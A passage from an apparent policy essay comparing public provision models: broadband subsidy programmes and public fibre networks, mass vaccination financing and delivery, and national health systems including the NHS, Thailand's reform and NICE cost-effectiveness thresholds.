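Even if a subsidised network is finished, a company might have built it without the subsidy. *Already Being Built* (Wallsten, 2026) tested this for six earlier subsidy programmes, excluding BEAD. It compared places that received money with similar places that did not, measuring the share of locations where a customer could buy a connection with speeds of at least 100 megabits per second for downloads and 20 for uploads.

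The largest auction in the study was the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund of 2020. Companies competed by bidding down the subsidy they would accept, and the winners were awarded $9.2 billion over ten years. The FCC later rejected some winners and others withdrew, so similar areas that went without the subsidy could serve as a comparison. Access rose by 49 percentage points in the subsidised areas and by 30 points in the others. After matching similar areas and weighting them by size, Wallsten attributes 17 points of the increase to the subsidy. Service came about four months sooner on average across all subsidised locations. The government had so far paid $610 per location, so each year of earlier service at one location cost about $1,900.

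| Programme | Rise in access, subsidised areas (points) | Rise in access, comparison areas (points) | Rise caused by the subsidy (points) | Years sooner, on average | Public cost of one year sooner at one location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Digital Opportunity Fund | 49 | 30 | 17 | 0.32 | $1,900 |
| Connect America Fund auction, 2018 | 35 | 24 | 10 | 0.56 | At least $2,080 |
| Enhanced A-CAM (yearly payments to rural phone companies) | 8 | 7 | None detected | – | – |
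| Capital Projects Fund | 55 | 51 | 3.5 | 0.59 (projected) | $7,100 to $11,600 |
| Wisconsin state grants | 81 | 39 | 43 | 0.97 | $2,850 |

Wisconsin's programme, which gave grants for particular projects, had by far the largest effect. Wallsten compared the areas that won grants with areas whose applications narrowly failed. The weakest results came from Enhanced A-CAM, which pays existing rural carriers about $1 billion a year for fifteen years, although the data cover only its first two and a half years. Comparison areas may have received money from other programmes, in which case these figures understate the total effect of subsidies.

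At $4,800 a location, BEAD would have to bring service forward by about two and a half years on average to match the cost of the Rural Digital Opportunity Fund auction. That is plausible, because BEAD is meant for places that other programmes left unserved, and 30 percent of locations in the auction's areas still had no qualifying service at the end of 2025. However, Neenan reports a New York Law School study that found networks had already reached 20 percent of the locations in 69 percent of BEAD project areas. Those locations need no subsidy, and the rest may need less where a network is already growing.

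### Chattanooga's electric utility

EPB, the city-owned utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, distributes electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority. In the late 2000s it decided to run fibre through its whole service area, both to control automatic switches on its power lines and to sell internet, phone and television service. It sold about $220 million in bonds and received a federal grant of about $111 million to modernise the grid. Together these came to roughly $1,900 for each of the 170,000 or so homes and businesses it could serve, including equipment for the power network. In 2010 EPB became the first American provider to offer one gigabit per second to every customer in its territory. The gigabit plan cost $350 a month at first and about $70 within a few years. By the end of the decade, more than 100,000 homes and businesses were subscribing.

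EPB already had poles, repair crews, a billing system and a customer in nearly every building. Its fibre also served the electric grid, where switches could route power around a fallen tree and shorten outages. A city with no electric utility would have to build its network without these savings, and few cities can expect a federal grant for a third of the cost. Comcast, the local cable company, sued to stop the project and lost. It later offered two-gigabit service in Chattanooga, so the public network may also have benefited people who never subscribed to it.

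### Open access in Stockholm

Stockholm took a different approach in 1994, when it founded a company called Stokab to lay fibre and lease it to anyone on equal terms. Under this model, known as open access, a network owner rents its lines to competing retailers, who set their own prices and deal with the customers. Stokab leases "dark" fibre, meaning bare strands of glass. The tenant attaches equipment at each end and chooses the connection speed. Since Stokab sells no internet service itself, it has no reason to favour one retailer over another.

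Fibre suits this arrangement because the cable in the street is close to a natural monopoly, but many retailers can share it. By the early 2010s Stokab had spent roughly five billion kronor, raised from loans and leases rather than local taxes, and it made a profit. More than 100 operators use the network, which reaches about 90 percent of Stockholm's households. Stokab first connected businesses, hospitals and the city's own offices, so it had paying customers before it extended the network to housing. Stockholm is also dense, and many people live in large blocks where one cable from the street reaches dozens of flats.

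Some American places are copying the model on a smaller scale. Los Alamos County, New Mexico, is building a $35 million open-access network for its 19,400 residents, about $1,800 a person, according to *Los Alamos Prepares To Light Up Open Access Fiber Network* by Community Networks, whose publisher campaigns for public networks. Subscriptions should cover the running costs, but the county funded construction with bonds backed by a tax on local sales, so taxpayers bear the risk if too few people sign up. Community Networks also reports that California has spent $3.2 billion on a state-owned "middle-mile" network, the trunk lines that link towns to the wider internet, and has connected its first customer, the Bishop Paiute Tribe. Private companies can rent these lines, but someone still has to pay for the final connection to each house.

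### Australia's change of plan

Australia attempted open access nationwide. In 2009 a Labor government announced the National Broadband Network, a publicly owned wholesale company that would bring fibre to more than 90 percent of premises and use fixed wireless and satellites for the rest. The government estimated the cost at A$43 billion. The company agreed to pay the former telephone monopoly, Telstra, about A$11 billion to use its ducts and move its customers to the new network, which removed the main competitor. Construction was slow, and by mid-2013 fibre had reached only about 200,000 premises, far fewer than planned.

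The conservative coalition that won the 2013 election switched to a mixture of technologies. For millions of homes, fibre would end at a cabinet in the neighbourhood, and the old copper telephone wire would carry the signal the rest of the way. This cost roughly half as much per home as fibre to the door, but speeds on copper fall as the wire gets longer. Before the election, the coalition had promised to finish the network for A$29.5 billion. A review it commissioned in office estimated that the mixed network would cost A$41 billion and an all-fibre one A$73 billion. The network had cost A$51 billion when the government declared it complete in 2020.

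The same coalition then began to replace copper with fibre. It announced A$3.5 billion of fixed-line upgrades in 2020, Labor added A$2.4 billion in 2022, and in 2025 the government and the company committed A$3.8 billion to reach most of the remaining copper connections by 2030. Adding these sums to the original cost gives nearly A$61 billion, less than the A$73 billion estimated for fibre from the start. Using copper first may therefore have saved money, although critics have always disputed the A$73 billion figure, and the public spent years with slower service. The same owner delivered both fast and slow lines, which suggests that technology affected speed more than ownership did.

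About 12.5 million premises can now use the network, and about 8.6 million do. Wholesale prices have been a recurring problem. Part of what retailers paid used to depend on how much capacity they reserved, so they reserved as little as they could, and connections slowed in the evenings. The company has since dropped the capacity charge on faster plans. It still has to recover a large fixed cost from a wholesale price that retailers and politicians want kept low. As of mid-2024, it had never made an annual profit after interest and depreciation.

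### Prices, debts and the law

American evidence on price favours public networks. Talbot, Hessekiel and Kehl (2018), in *Community-Owned Fiber Networks*, compared the cheapest broadband plans of locally owned fibre networks and their private competitors in 27 communities. The public network's average price over four years was lower in 23 of them, and its pricing was clearer. But the comparison covers only networks that were operating and had a competitor with published prices. A price can also be low because taxpayers or electricity customers cover part of the cost.

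*Municipal Fiber in the United States* (Yoo, Lambert and Pfenninger, 2022) examined the accounts of 15 city networks from 2010 to 2019. None brought in enough cash to stay solvent in the short run without outside money or debt relief, and 87 percent were not on course to do so in the long run. The study counted only the money the networks earned, not savings for residents or any effect on private competitors, though cities must still repay their bonds in cash.

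Provo, Utah, borrowed about $39 million for a network that failed to attract enough customers. The city sold it to Google for one dollar in 2013, and households kept paying off the debt through a $5.35 monthly charge on their utility bills. Burlington, Vermont, used about $17 million of city funds to keep its network going, damaged its credit rating and was sued by Citibank. A group of Utah cities called UTOPIA also struggled and pledged sales-tax revenue to cover about $185 million of debt. It recovered after it began building where enough residents had signed up, and it still leases its lines to competing retailers.

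About 16 states restrict publicly owned networks. Tennessee does not let EPB sell internet service outside its electricity territory, even to neighbours who have no good alternative. The FCC tried to override the laws of Tennessee and North Carolina in 2015, but a federal appeals court ruled the next year that it had no power to do so. Defenders of these laws argue that private investors may stay away because a city can borrow cheaply, regulate its rivals and survive losses that would close a private firm. They also argue that residents who never subscribe still bear the risk. Opponents argue that voters can judge that risk for themselves, and that a blanket ban protects existing companies in places they have chosen not to serve. Colorado repealed its restrictions in 2023 and Minnesota followed in 2024. Requiring a public vote and separate accounts would address much of the concern about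 taxpayers without ruling out a network like Chattanooga's.

### Where each model worked

Payments to companies achieved most where the government knew which buildings lacked service and paid for a specific project to reach them. This requires accurate maps, and GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that small communities find it hard to challenge mistakes in the FCC's maps. The Connect America Fund set weak standards. It paid the largest telephone companies billions of dollars to raise rural download speeds to only 10 megabits per second, and the payments began months before the FCC raised its definition of broadband to 25, as *Global Broadband Prices*, on the blog POTs and PANs, complains. The same blog credits the later auction with helping many rural electric cooperatives start building fibre. These bidders already owned the poles and expected to stay in the area.

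Public networks did best where they already had assets or customers to start with, as EPB and Stokab did, and could expand as income arrived. A new city network has to win subscribers fast enough to meet its bond payments, often against a cable company that can cut its prices for a few years. An open-access network needs less marketing and customer service but earns less per line to repay its debt, so it needs either a dense city or a lender prepared to wait. A national network also needs political agreement that outlasts the decade or more it takes to build.

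Neither model can make remote customers profitable. Australia's public company loses money on satellite and fixed-wireless service, so since 2021 the government has charged fast fixed-line networks, including the company's own, about A$7 a month for each active broadband connection to help cover the losses. The number of these connections has held up far better than the voice revenue that finances the American fund.

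## Mass vaccination: buying for everyone and giving it free

A household without electric light or broadband bears most of the loss itself, but a child without a measles vaccine can infect other children, including babies too young for the injection. Economists call these effects on others externalities. Governments have responded by buying vaccines in bulk and giving them away. Some have also rewarded families who accept them or punished those who refuse.

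### The herd immunity threshold

Suppose one infected person would pass a disease to *R* others in a population where nobody is immune. If a share *p* of people are immune, the same person infects only *R* × (1 − *p*) others. An outbreak shrinks once this number falls below 1, which happens when *p* exceeds the herd immunity threshold of 1 − 1/*R*. Smallpox had an *R* of roughly 5, so its threshold was 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent. A common estimate for measles is an *R* of 15, which gives a threshold of 93 percent. Because the measles vaccine fails in a few children, health agencies aim for 95 percent coverage.

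When families buy vaccines privately, coverage tends to stop short of the threshold, because a family has less reason to vaccinate once its neighbours have. Suppose a disease has an *R* of 5 and the vaccine always works. Each family regards an infection as a $40 loss, and vaccination costs $20, including the dose, the journey and the lost work. Families will then vaccinate only while an unvaccinated child's chance of infection is above 50 percent. In a standard model of a single epidemic, that chance, *a*, satisfies *a* = 1 − e^(−*R*(1 − *p*)*a*), where *p* is the share of people vaccinated. It falls to 50 percent when 72 percent of people are vaccinated, so coverage stops there and 14 percent of the population catches the disease.

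If the government pays for the dose and only $4 of inconvenience remains, families keep getting vaccinated until the risk of illness for an unvaccinated person falls to 10 percent. Coverage reaches 79 percent, and about 2 percent of the population falls ill. To reach 80 percent, someone has to compensate families for the remaining $4. Real families differ from one another and misjudge their risks, but the calculation shows why inconvenience may deter people even when the vaccine is free.

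Tetanus is an exception because people catch it from contaminated wounds, not from each other. The vaccine therefore protects only the people who receive it and the newborns of vaccinated mothers. The case for giving it away is that some people cannot afford it and that it serves the interests of children, who cannot choose for themselves.

### Smallpox: from whole populations to single outbreaks

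In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign against smallpox, which then infected at least 10 million people a year in about 30 countries. It planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of people in each country and then deal with the remaining outbreaks. Two inventions made this affordable. Freeze-dried vaccine survived for weeks in tropical heat. A two-pronged needle, which a villager could learn to use in minutes, held a drop of vaccine between its prongs and used about a quarter as much as older methods.

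India began trying to vaccinate its whole population in 1962, but smallpox persisted after hundreds of millions of doses. Vaccinators repeatedly vaccinated schoolchildren and others who were easy to find, and missed migrants and the poor in crowded districts. High average coverage does little for a slum where half the people are unprotected, because with an *R* of 5, each case there still infects 2.5 others on average.

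A vaccine shortage led to a better method. When smallpox broke out in eastern Nigeria in December 1966, the American doctor William Foege and his colleagues had too little vaccine for a mass campaign. They asked missionaries with radios to report cases, then vaccinated the people around each patient and in the places where the infection was likely to spread next. Smallpox disappeared from the region within months, although fewer than half its people had received the vaccine. WHO gradually adopted this approach, known as surveillance and containment. In India in the mid-1970s, more than 100,000 workers went from house to house with a picture of a child with smallpox and offered a reward for reporting a case. Teams then posted guards at each patient's door and vaccinated the surrounding households.

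Smallpox suited this method unusually well. Patients seldom infected others before they felt ill, the rash was easy to recognize, and no animal carried the virus. The vaccine could also protect people who received it a few days after exposure. Measles, by contrast, spreads for several days before its rash appears, so a search team would usually arrive too late.

The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and foreign donors paid roughly a third of it. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to keep smallpox out, so rich countries quickly recovered their contributions.

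### A schedule for every birth

Most diseases cannot be eradicated this way, so health workers have to vaccinate each new generation. Tuberculosis vaccination in Europe after the Second World War had already reached more than 11 million children by 1950 (Mirza, Lemango and Lindstrand, 2025, *Expanded Programme on Immunization (EPI)*). In 1974 WHO's member states set up the Expanded Programme on Immunization to offer every child in the world vaccines against smallpox and six other diseases, including measles, polio and tetanus.

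The programme's main tool was a timetable. Its 1984 schedule put the tuberculosis vaccine at birth, vaccines against polio, diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough at 6, 10 and 14 weeks, and the measles vaccine at nine months. From this schedule, a health ministry that knows how many babies to expect can work out how many doses each clinic will need. The doses travel through a "cold chain" of refrigerators and insulated boxes, since most vaccines spoil in the heat.

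The share of the world's infants who received a third dose of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose from less than 5 percent in 1974 to 86 percent in 2019, according to *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). Health agencies use third-dose coverage to judge a whole vaccination programme, because a child receives the third dose only if the clinic has stock and the family comes back twice.

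### Buying together and paying by income

Pooled procurement, in which one buyer purchases for many countries, keeps the price of these doses down. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, forecasts how many doses poorer countries will need, invites manufacturers to bid and signs the contracts. WHO checks the vaccines' quality beforehand, a service that PATH's *Vaccine market-shaping 1980-2010* dates to the 1980s. Since 1979, countries in the Americas have had their own purchasing fund, which pays the manufacturer and lets each country repay it afterwards.

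Large orders lower a manufacturer's cost per dose, and a buyer for dozens of countries can bargain harder than any one of them. Companies also accept low prices in poor countries because they can charge more elsewhere. In 2019 UNICEF paid as little as $2.90 a dose for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Poorer countries in the Americas paid at least $12, and the US government paid $137 (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*).

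Much of the money comes from Gavi, founded in 2000 as an alliance of governments, UN agencies, companies and foundations. Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026) reports that the 57 countries it supports immunised a record 73 million children with its vaccines in 2025.

Families pay nothing, but their governments pay a share that rises with national income. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) sets out the 2010 rules. The poorest countries paid $0.20 a dose. Countries in a middle group started at $0.20 and paid 15 percent more each year. Countries that had become too rich for Gavi's help moved up in equal steps over five years to the full price, which was then $3.50.

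Most of the increase came after a country passed the income limit. Before that, at 15 percent a year, it would still pay only 40 cents a dose after five years and would need more than 20 years to reach $3.50. For a country with a million births a year and three doses per child, the yearly bill would go from $600,000 at the lowest rate to $10.5 million at $3.50. Gavi has since revised the schedule but kept the principle.

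### Paying for a vaccine before the factory exists

A strong buyer can also deter suppliers. Once a company has built a factory, the buyer can press for a price that covers the cost of making each dose but not the cost of the factory. Companies foresee this and build too little capacity. The first modern pneumococcal vaccine for children went on sale in rich countries in 2000, but no Gavi-supported country introduced it until 2009.

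An advance market commitment is meant to solve this problem. It is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone supplies it. Economists first proposed it to encourage research on diseases such as malaria, with payment only if a vaccine worked. But for the first trial, donors chose pneumococcal vaccines that were already in late development. In 2007 the Gates Foundation and the governments of Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia and Norway pledged $1.5 billion.

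A company that joined had to supply a fixed number of doses each year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. Gavi and the receiving country paid this price. For roughly the first fifth of the doses, the donors' fund added another $3.50 per dose to help pay for the factory. Gavi aimed for 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised 15 percent of that target, for example, could draw 15 percent of the fund.

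In March 2010 the British company GSK promised 30 million doses a year, which entitled it to $225 million, according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*. That was enough to pay a top-up of $3.50 a dose on 64.3 million doses, a little over two years' supply.

| GSK's first contract | Doses | Received per dose | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the top-up | 64.3 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| Without the top-up | 235.7 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
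| Whole contract | 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1,275 million |

GSK cut its basic price to $3.05 from 2017. The combined schedule for GSK and its American rival Pfizer suggests that about half of GSK's doses came after that, in which case the contract brought in about $1.2 billion. Basic-price payments came to far more than the top-up. Snyder and colleagues calculated that meeting the whole target for ten years would cost Gavi $6.3 billion, four times the donors' fund.

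Tying the money to promised capacity gave companies a strong reason to build large factories. Snyder and colleagues modelled a single profit-maximizing company and found that it would supply all 200 million doses a year under the actual rules. If it could draw the whole fund however little it promised, it would build a small factory, supply 55 million doses a year and collect the same money more slowly. They also found that a 50 percent chance of no demand would keep such a company out. UNICEF addressed this risk by guaranteeing to buy part of the agreed supply for three years, starting at 20 percent of a year's doses and dropping by five percentage points each year.

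By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the pneumococcal vaccine. Kremer and colleagues compared it with the vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. If it had spread at the rotavirus vaccine's rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. A comparison with one vaccine cannot establish how much the commitment contributed, and rotavirus vaccines also had safety scares and funding problems. Gavi's final evaluation concluded that the commitment increased supply and sped up uptake, but found no evidence that it sped up research and concluded that demand might have been high without it.

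### Did the donors overpay?

Critics attacked the price from the start. Light's *Saving the pneumococcal AMC and GAVI* (2011) called the commitment a costly "surplus contract" and blamed it for much of a $4.1 billion gap in Gavi's budget. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) renewed the attack when COVAX, the scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, borrowed from the design. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) points out that 82 percent of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, which already had vaccines in development and did not have to disclose their costs. The Serum Institute of India, the first new competitor, joined only in 2020, charged $2 a dose and received 5 percent of the fund.

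Kremer and colleagues, who had helped design the commitment, reply that a low offer was the greater danger. A company might refuse it for reasons other than manufacturing cost, such as fear that richer countries would demand the same price, and children would go without the vaccine. On their assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 percent chance that a company would refuse the lower price. They concede that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less.

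That concession matters because Pfizer and GSK contracted to supply 1.65 billion doses, so every 10 cents per dose added $165 million. The Serum Institute's $2 price is weaker evidence of overpayment, because it came a decade later from a company that had received large development grants, and nobody could have bought from it in 2010. But donors could have asked for audited costs, and MSF is right that they negotiated without them.

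### Lentils in Udaipur

Many children went unvaccinated even where vaccines were cheap for the buyer and free for families. Public clinics in rural Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, offered free vaccines, but in 2004–05 less than 2 percent of young children in one poor area there had completed the basic course. On a typical working day, 45 percent of the nurses were absent from their village clinics.

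Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2010), in *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India*, tested two ways to raise vaccination rates in 134 villages. In 30 villages chosen at random, the charity Seva Mandir held a vaccination camp on the same date every month, from 11 a.m. to 2 p.m. Staff took dated photographs to prove their attendance, and 95 percent of the planned camps took place. Another 30 villages had the same camps, but parents also received a kilogram of lentils for each vaccination and a set of metal plates when the child completed the course. The lentils were worth about a dollar, three-quarters of a day's wage. The other 74 villages had only the usual clinics.

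About 18 months later, researchers asked mothers which vaccines their children had received. They checked the answers against vaccination cards, camp records and the scar that the tuberculosis vaccine leaves. *Incentives for Immunization* (2011), by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, breaks the results down by number of vaccinations.

| Share of children aged 1 to 3 with at least | Usual clinics | Reliable camps | Reliable camps and lentils |
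|---|---|---|---|
| One vaccination | 50% | 78% | 74% |
| Two | 39% | 70% | 70% |
| Three | 20% | 42% | 55% |
| Four | 10% | 23% | 46% |
| Five (full course) | 6% | 18% | 39% |

Reliable camps brought in most families for a first visit, so few parents can have had strong objections to vaccination. The lentils brought families back for later visits, which Banerjee and colleagues attribute to procrastination. In their account, parents put off the trip because it is a small nuisance now and the benefit is distant and invisible, and a small reward is enough to get them to go.

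The gifts also cut the cost of fully immunising a child by about half, to $27.94 compared with $55.83 at camps without lentils. This was because a nurse on the same salary gave an average of 13.4 vaccinations a day at a camp with lentils and 4.5 at a camp without them.

Even a 39 percent immunization rate is far too low for herd immunity. Seva Mandir had also worked in the area for decades and had the villagers' trust, which a government could not count on everywhere. Every village that offered lentils also had a reliable camp, so the experiment can't show how gifts would affect vaccination at a clinic that is often shut.

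### How many lives?

Vaccination saved 154 million lives between 1974 and 2024, including those of 146 million children under five, according to Shattock and colleagues. They attribute to vaccines 40 percent of the worldwide fall in infant mortality over the period, and 52 percent of the fall in Africa. Measles vaccine accounts for 93.7 million of the lives saved.

Shattock and colleagues estimated how many deaths vaccines had prevented by comparing the real world with a simulated one in which nobody received a vaccine after 1974. They combined 22 models covering 14 diseases. They simulated the spread of measles and polio in 194 countries, year by year. For eight other diseases, including rotavirus and hepatitis B, they used detailed models of up to 110 countries from 2000 onwards and estimated the effects in other places and earlier years statistically. For diphtheria, tetanus, whooping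 cough and tuberculosis, they started from existing estimates of deaths in each country and worked out how many more there would have been without vaccination. Most of the models also included people whom vaccination protected indirectly by reducing the spread of disease.

The total leaves out smallpox, because the simulated world was free of it too, and it omits vaccines against Covid-19 and cervical cancer, so in those respects it is too low. But the comparison is with no vaccination at all, and many families in rich countries would have bought vaccines without any public programme. The total therefore measures the effect of all vaccination, which is larger than the effect of free public delivery. WHO paid for the study and employs several of its authors. Data for the 1970s are sparse, and for poorer countries without records the researchers assumed that coverage rose in a straight line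 from zero in 1974. They give no margin of error for the total.

### Contaminated doses, force and distrust

A mistake in a mass programme can harm thousands of people before anyone notices. In April 1955, days after the United States approved Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, children who had received doses from Cutter Laboratories in California began to fall ill. The company had failed to kill the virus in some batches, and government inspectors had missed the error. These batches caused about 40,000 cases of polio, mostly mild, left some 200 people with paralysis and killed ten. Some victims had not been vaccinated but caught the virus from someone who had.

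The government suspended the programme, tightened its tests and created a stronger regulator. Vaccination soon resumed, and American polio cases fell from about 29,000 in 1955 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. A jury later found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to compensate the victims. Lawsuits against vaccine makers multiplied in the following decades and drove several out of the business, until Congress set up a compensation fund in 1986, paid for by a tax on each dose. Such a fund is fair as well as practical, because the few people a vaccine injures have taken a risk that benefits everyone else.

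Governments have also forced people to be vaccinated, arguing that refusal endangers others. England made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853 and fined parents who refused. Protests grew so large that in 1898 Parliament let parents opt out on grounds of conscience. American states require vaccinations for school but allow exemptions. In the last years of smallpox in India and Bangladesh, some teams broke into homes and vaccinated people by force. This may have shortened the campaign, but it is a poor model for a routine programme, which depends on families returning five times.

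Distrust can undo years of progress in vaccination. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria halted polio vaccination after religious and political leaders claimed that the vaccine caused infertility. Many people there remembered a 1996 trial of a Pfizer antibiotic in which children had died. The boycott in Kano state lasted almost a year, and polio spread from Nigeria to countries that had been free of it.

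### The children still unreached

In 2025, 13.5 million infants received no vaccines, nearly 750,000 fewer than the year before, according to the joint WHO and UNICEF estimates in UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026). About 85 percent completed the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough course, a share that has barely changed since 2009. Only 84 percent had a first measles dose and 77 percent a second, well below the 95 percent needed, and 57 countries reported large or disruptive measles outbreaks.

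More than half of the children with no vaccine live in places affected by conflict or weak government, which have about a third of the world's children. Yet Sudan raised first-dose coverage by 35 percentage points in a year, in the middle of a war. In South Africa, which is at peace, coverage has fallen by 20 points since 2019, which WHO's head of immunisation attributes largely to tight budgets. Another 7.3 million infants started the schedule but dropped out before their first measles dose, much as the children in Udaipur had.

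These figures mostly predate the effects of large cuts in aid. Gavi sought $11.9 billion for its next five years but raised only about $9 billion, largely because the United States withdrew its support, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Reduction in Unvaccinated Children*. The US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that Gavi had to "re-earn" the public's trust. Gavi expects to save 600,000 fewer lives with the smaller budget. The damage may also be harder to measure, because countries submitted only 18 national vaccination surveys for the latest estimates, down from 50 a year earlier.

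### What free vaccination needs

Vaccines are suited to bulk buying because the same dose works for nearly every child. UNICEF can therefore write one contract for dozens of countries, which it could not do for power lines over different terrain. Governments that buy AI subscriptions for a whole population are similarly relying on one product to suit most people.

Vaccination needs continuous funding because about 129 million infants a year need a full course, whereas a power line serves a farm for decades. If a programme loses its funding for two years, two years' worth of children are left unprotected, and measles can spread quickly among them.

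Mass vaccination also requires people to give the injections. Gavi supplied the pneumococcal vaccine only to countries that already reached 70 percent of children with the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. This rule kept expensive doses out of clinics that could not use them, but it also made children with the worst clinics wait longest.

Finally, a pooled buyer has to predict demand and keep several manufacturers interested, and these aims can conflict. According to MSF, early forecasts for the pneumococcal vaccine were too low, and the resulting shortages delayed its introduction in 23 countries. Gavi's evaluation found that forecasts tended to be too high, which made manufacturers lose confidence in Gavi. UNICEF also held back part of each order to leave room for new suppliers. Kremer and colleagues think that this may have helped bring in the Serum Institute and its $2 vaccine,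 but that ordering the full amount sooner could have protected more children in the meantime.

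## National health systems: a right to care and a test for each technology

A national health system promises people whatever care they turn out to need, rather than the same short list of products that a vaccination programme offers everyone. It pays for this care from taxes or compulsory insurance. A single public body in England assesses most new medicines to decide whether they are worth their price, and the health service must then fund the ones it recommends. The government is now extending this arrangement to some AI tools.

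### Britain's National Health Service

Before 1948, compulsory insurance in Britain let lower-paid workers see a family doctor, but it generally left out their wives and children and did not pay for hospital treatment. The National Health Service (NHS) opened on 5 July 1948 and offered every resident doctors, hospitals, medicines, dentistry and glasses free of charge. Most of the money came from general taxation, so a person's right to care did not depend on having a job or having paid contributions. Germany and several other countries instead cover nearly everyone through compulsory insurance, funded largely by contributions from wages.

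The health minister, Aneurin Bevan, nationalised more than 2,500 hospitals that charities and local councils had owned. Family doctors resisted becoming state employees, so they stayed self-employed. The NHS paid them mainly a fixed yearly sum for each patient on their list. Patients normally see a family doctor first, and the doctor decides whether to refer them to a hospital specialist. This keeps many people with minor complaints out of hospitals, the most expensive part of the system.

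Demand for dentures and glasses soon exceeded forecasts, and in 1951 the government introduced charges for them. Bevan resigned in protest. For decades afterwards, local health authorities decided separately which new drugs to buy, so patients with the same disease could get different treatment depending on where they lived. The government set up what is now the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) in 1999 partly to end this "postcode lottery."

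### Thailand's 30-baht reform

Britain introduced the NHS everywhere on the same day, which makes its effects hard to separate from those of new drugs and rising incomes. Thailand's 2001 reform provides better evidence because it raised hospital funding much more in poor provinces than in rich ones. *The Great Equalizer* (Gruber, Hendren and Townsend, 2013) describes how the government began paying public hospitals 1,200 baht (about $30) a year for each person the scheme covered in their province. Patients paid 30 baht (about $0.75) per visit. The scheme started in a few pilot provinces and covered the whole country by November 2001.

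An older programme already entitled poor people, children and the elderly to free care, but it gave hospitals only about 250 baht a year for each of them. The reform kept their care free and raised its funding almost fivefold. For people without insurance, it replaced the fees they had paid with a fixed sum from the state, rather than increasing funding. Civil servants and employees of registered firms kept their own insurance, so Gruber and colleagues could use them as a comparison group.

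| Group | Share of population | Price to the patient | Hospital funding | Rise in hospital admissions, relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, young and elderly in the old free scheme | About 30% | Free before and after | 250 baht a person, then 1,200 | 12% |
| Uninsured | About 50% | Fees or a 500-baht yearly household card, then 30 baht a visit | Patients' payments and a state top-up, then 1,200 baht a person | 8% |
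| Civil servants and formal employees | About 20% | Unchanged | Unchanged | – |

The larger increase came among people whose price had not changed. They had been entitled to free care for years, but hospitals had little money to treat them and, Gruber and colleagues infer, had ways to limit their care. Within this group, the admission rate rose by more than twice as many percentage points among infants and women in their twenties as among everyone else.

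Before the reform, provinces with a larger share of people in the old free scheme had higher infant mortality, but this link disappeared afterwards. For each additional 10 percentage points of a province's population in the scheme, infant mortality fell by an extra 0.65 deaths per 1,000 births. Gruber and colleagues checked whether hospitals had merely changed how they kept records, and found no effect on the number of recorded births. The result also held after they adjusted for each province's income, so a general economic boom in poor areas is an unlikely explanation.

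Gruber and colleagues' firm finding is that the gap in infant mortality between poor and rich provinces closed. It is less certain that infant mortality fell nationally. If nothing changed for families outside the old scheme, the estimate implies about two fewer deaths per 1,000 births nationwide, a fall of 13 to 30 percent depending on which baseline is right. But the official registry, which misses many infant deaths, shows no significant national drop. Gruber and colleagues also can't rule out that mortality rose in richer provinces, which gained less money, although hospital use increased there too.

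### How NICE decides

NICE's committees compare a new treatment with the one the NHS already uses. They measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction. To find the fraction, researchers usually ask patients how much trouble they have with moving around, washing and dressing, everyday activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. They then convert the answers into a score, using a survey of how bad the public thinks each combination of problems would be.

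Suppose a patient will live five years with a score of 0.6, for a total of 3 QALYs. A new drug doesn't prolong the patient's life but raises the score to 0.7, for a total of 3.5. The gain is half a QALY. The committee then works out the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

(cost of new treatment − cost of current treatment) ÷ (QALYs with new treatment − QALYs with current treatment)

If the new drug costs £12,000 more over the five years, the ratio is £12,000 ÷ 0.5, or £24,000 per QALY.

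For more than two decades NICE compared this ratio with a range of £20,000 to £30,000. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), a medicine had to fall below the range for a straightforward recommendation. Within the range, the committee also weighed factors such as the uncertainty of the evidence, and above it the medicine did not count as cost-effective. In December 2025 the government announced a new range of £25,000 to £35,000, which took effect in the spring of 2026. The £24,000 drug has therefore moved from the middle of the range to just below it. Its maker could also ask for a higher price, because at the top of the range half a QALY now justifies an extra cost of £17,500, up from £15,000.

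The change covers only treatments that go through NICE's full technology appraisals, and NICE does not routinely reopen earlier refusals. It uses a separate range of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for drugs that treat very rare diseases, because companies find it hard to develop and test a drug for so few patients. It also accepts higher prices for treatments of the most severe diseases.

Once NICE recommends a medicine in a technology appraisal, the NHS in England must normally make funding available within three months. This duty gives patients throughout England a right to medicines that NICE judges to be good value. It also gives companies a strong reason to lower their prices enough to win a recommendation, which helps explain why NICE recommends 91 percent of the treatments it evaluates. NICE expects the higher cost-effectiveness range to add three to five medicines a year to the about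 70 it already approves.

### Who pays for the new drug

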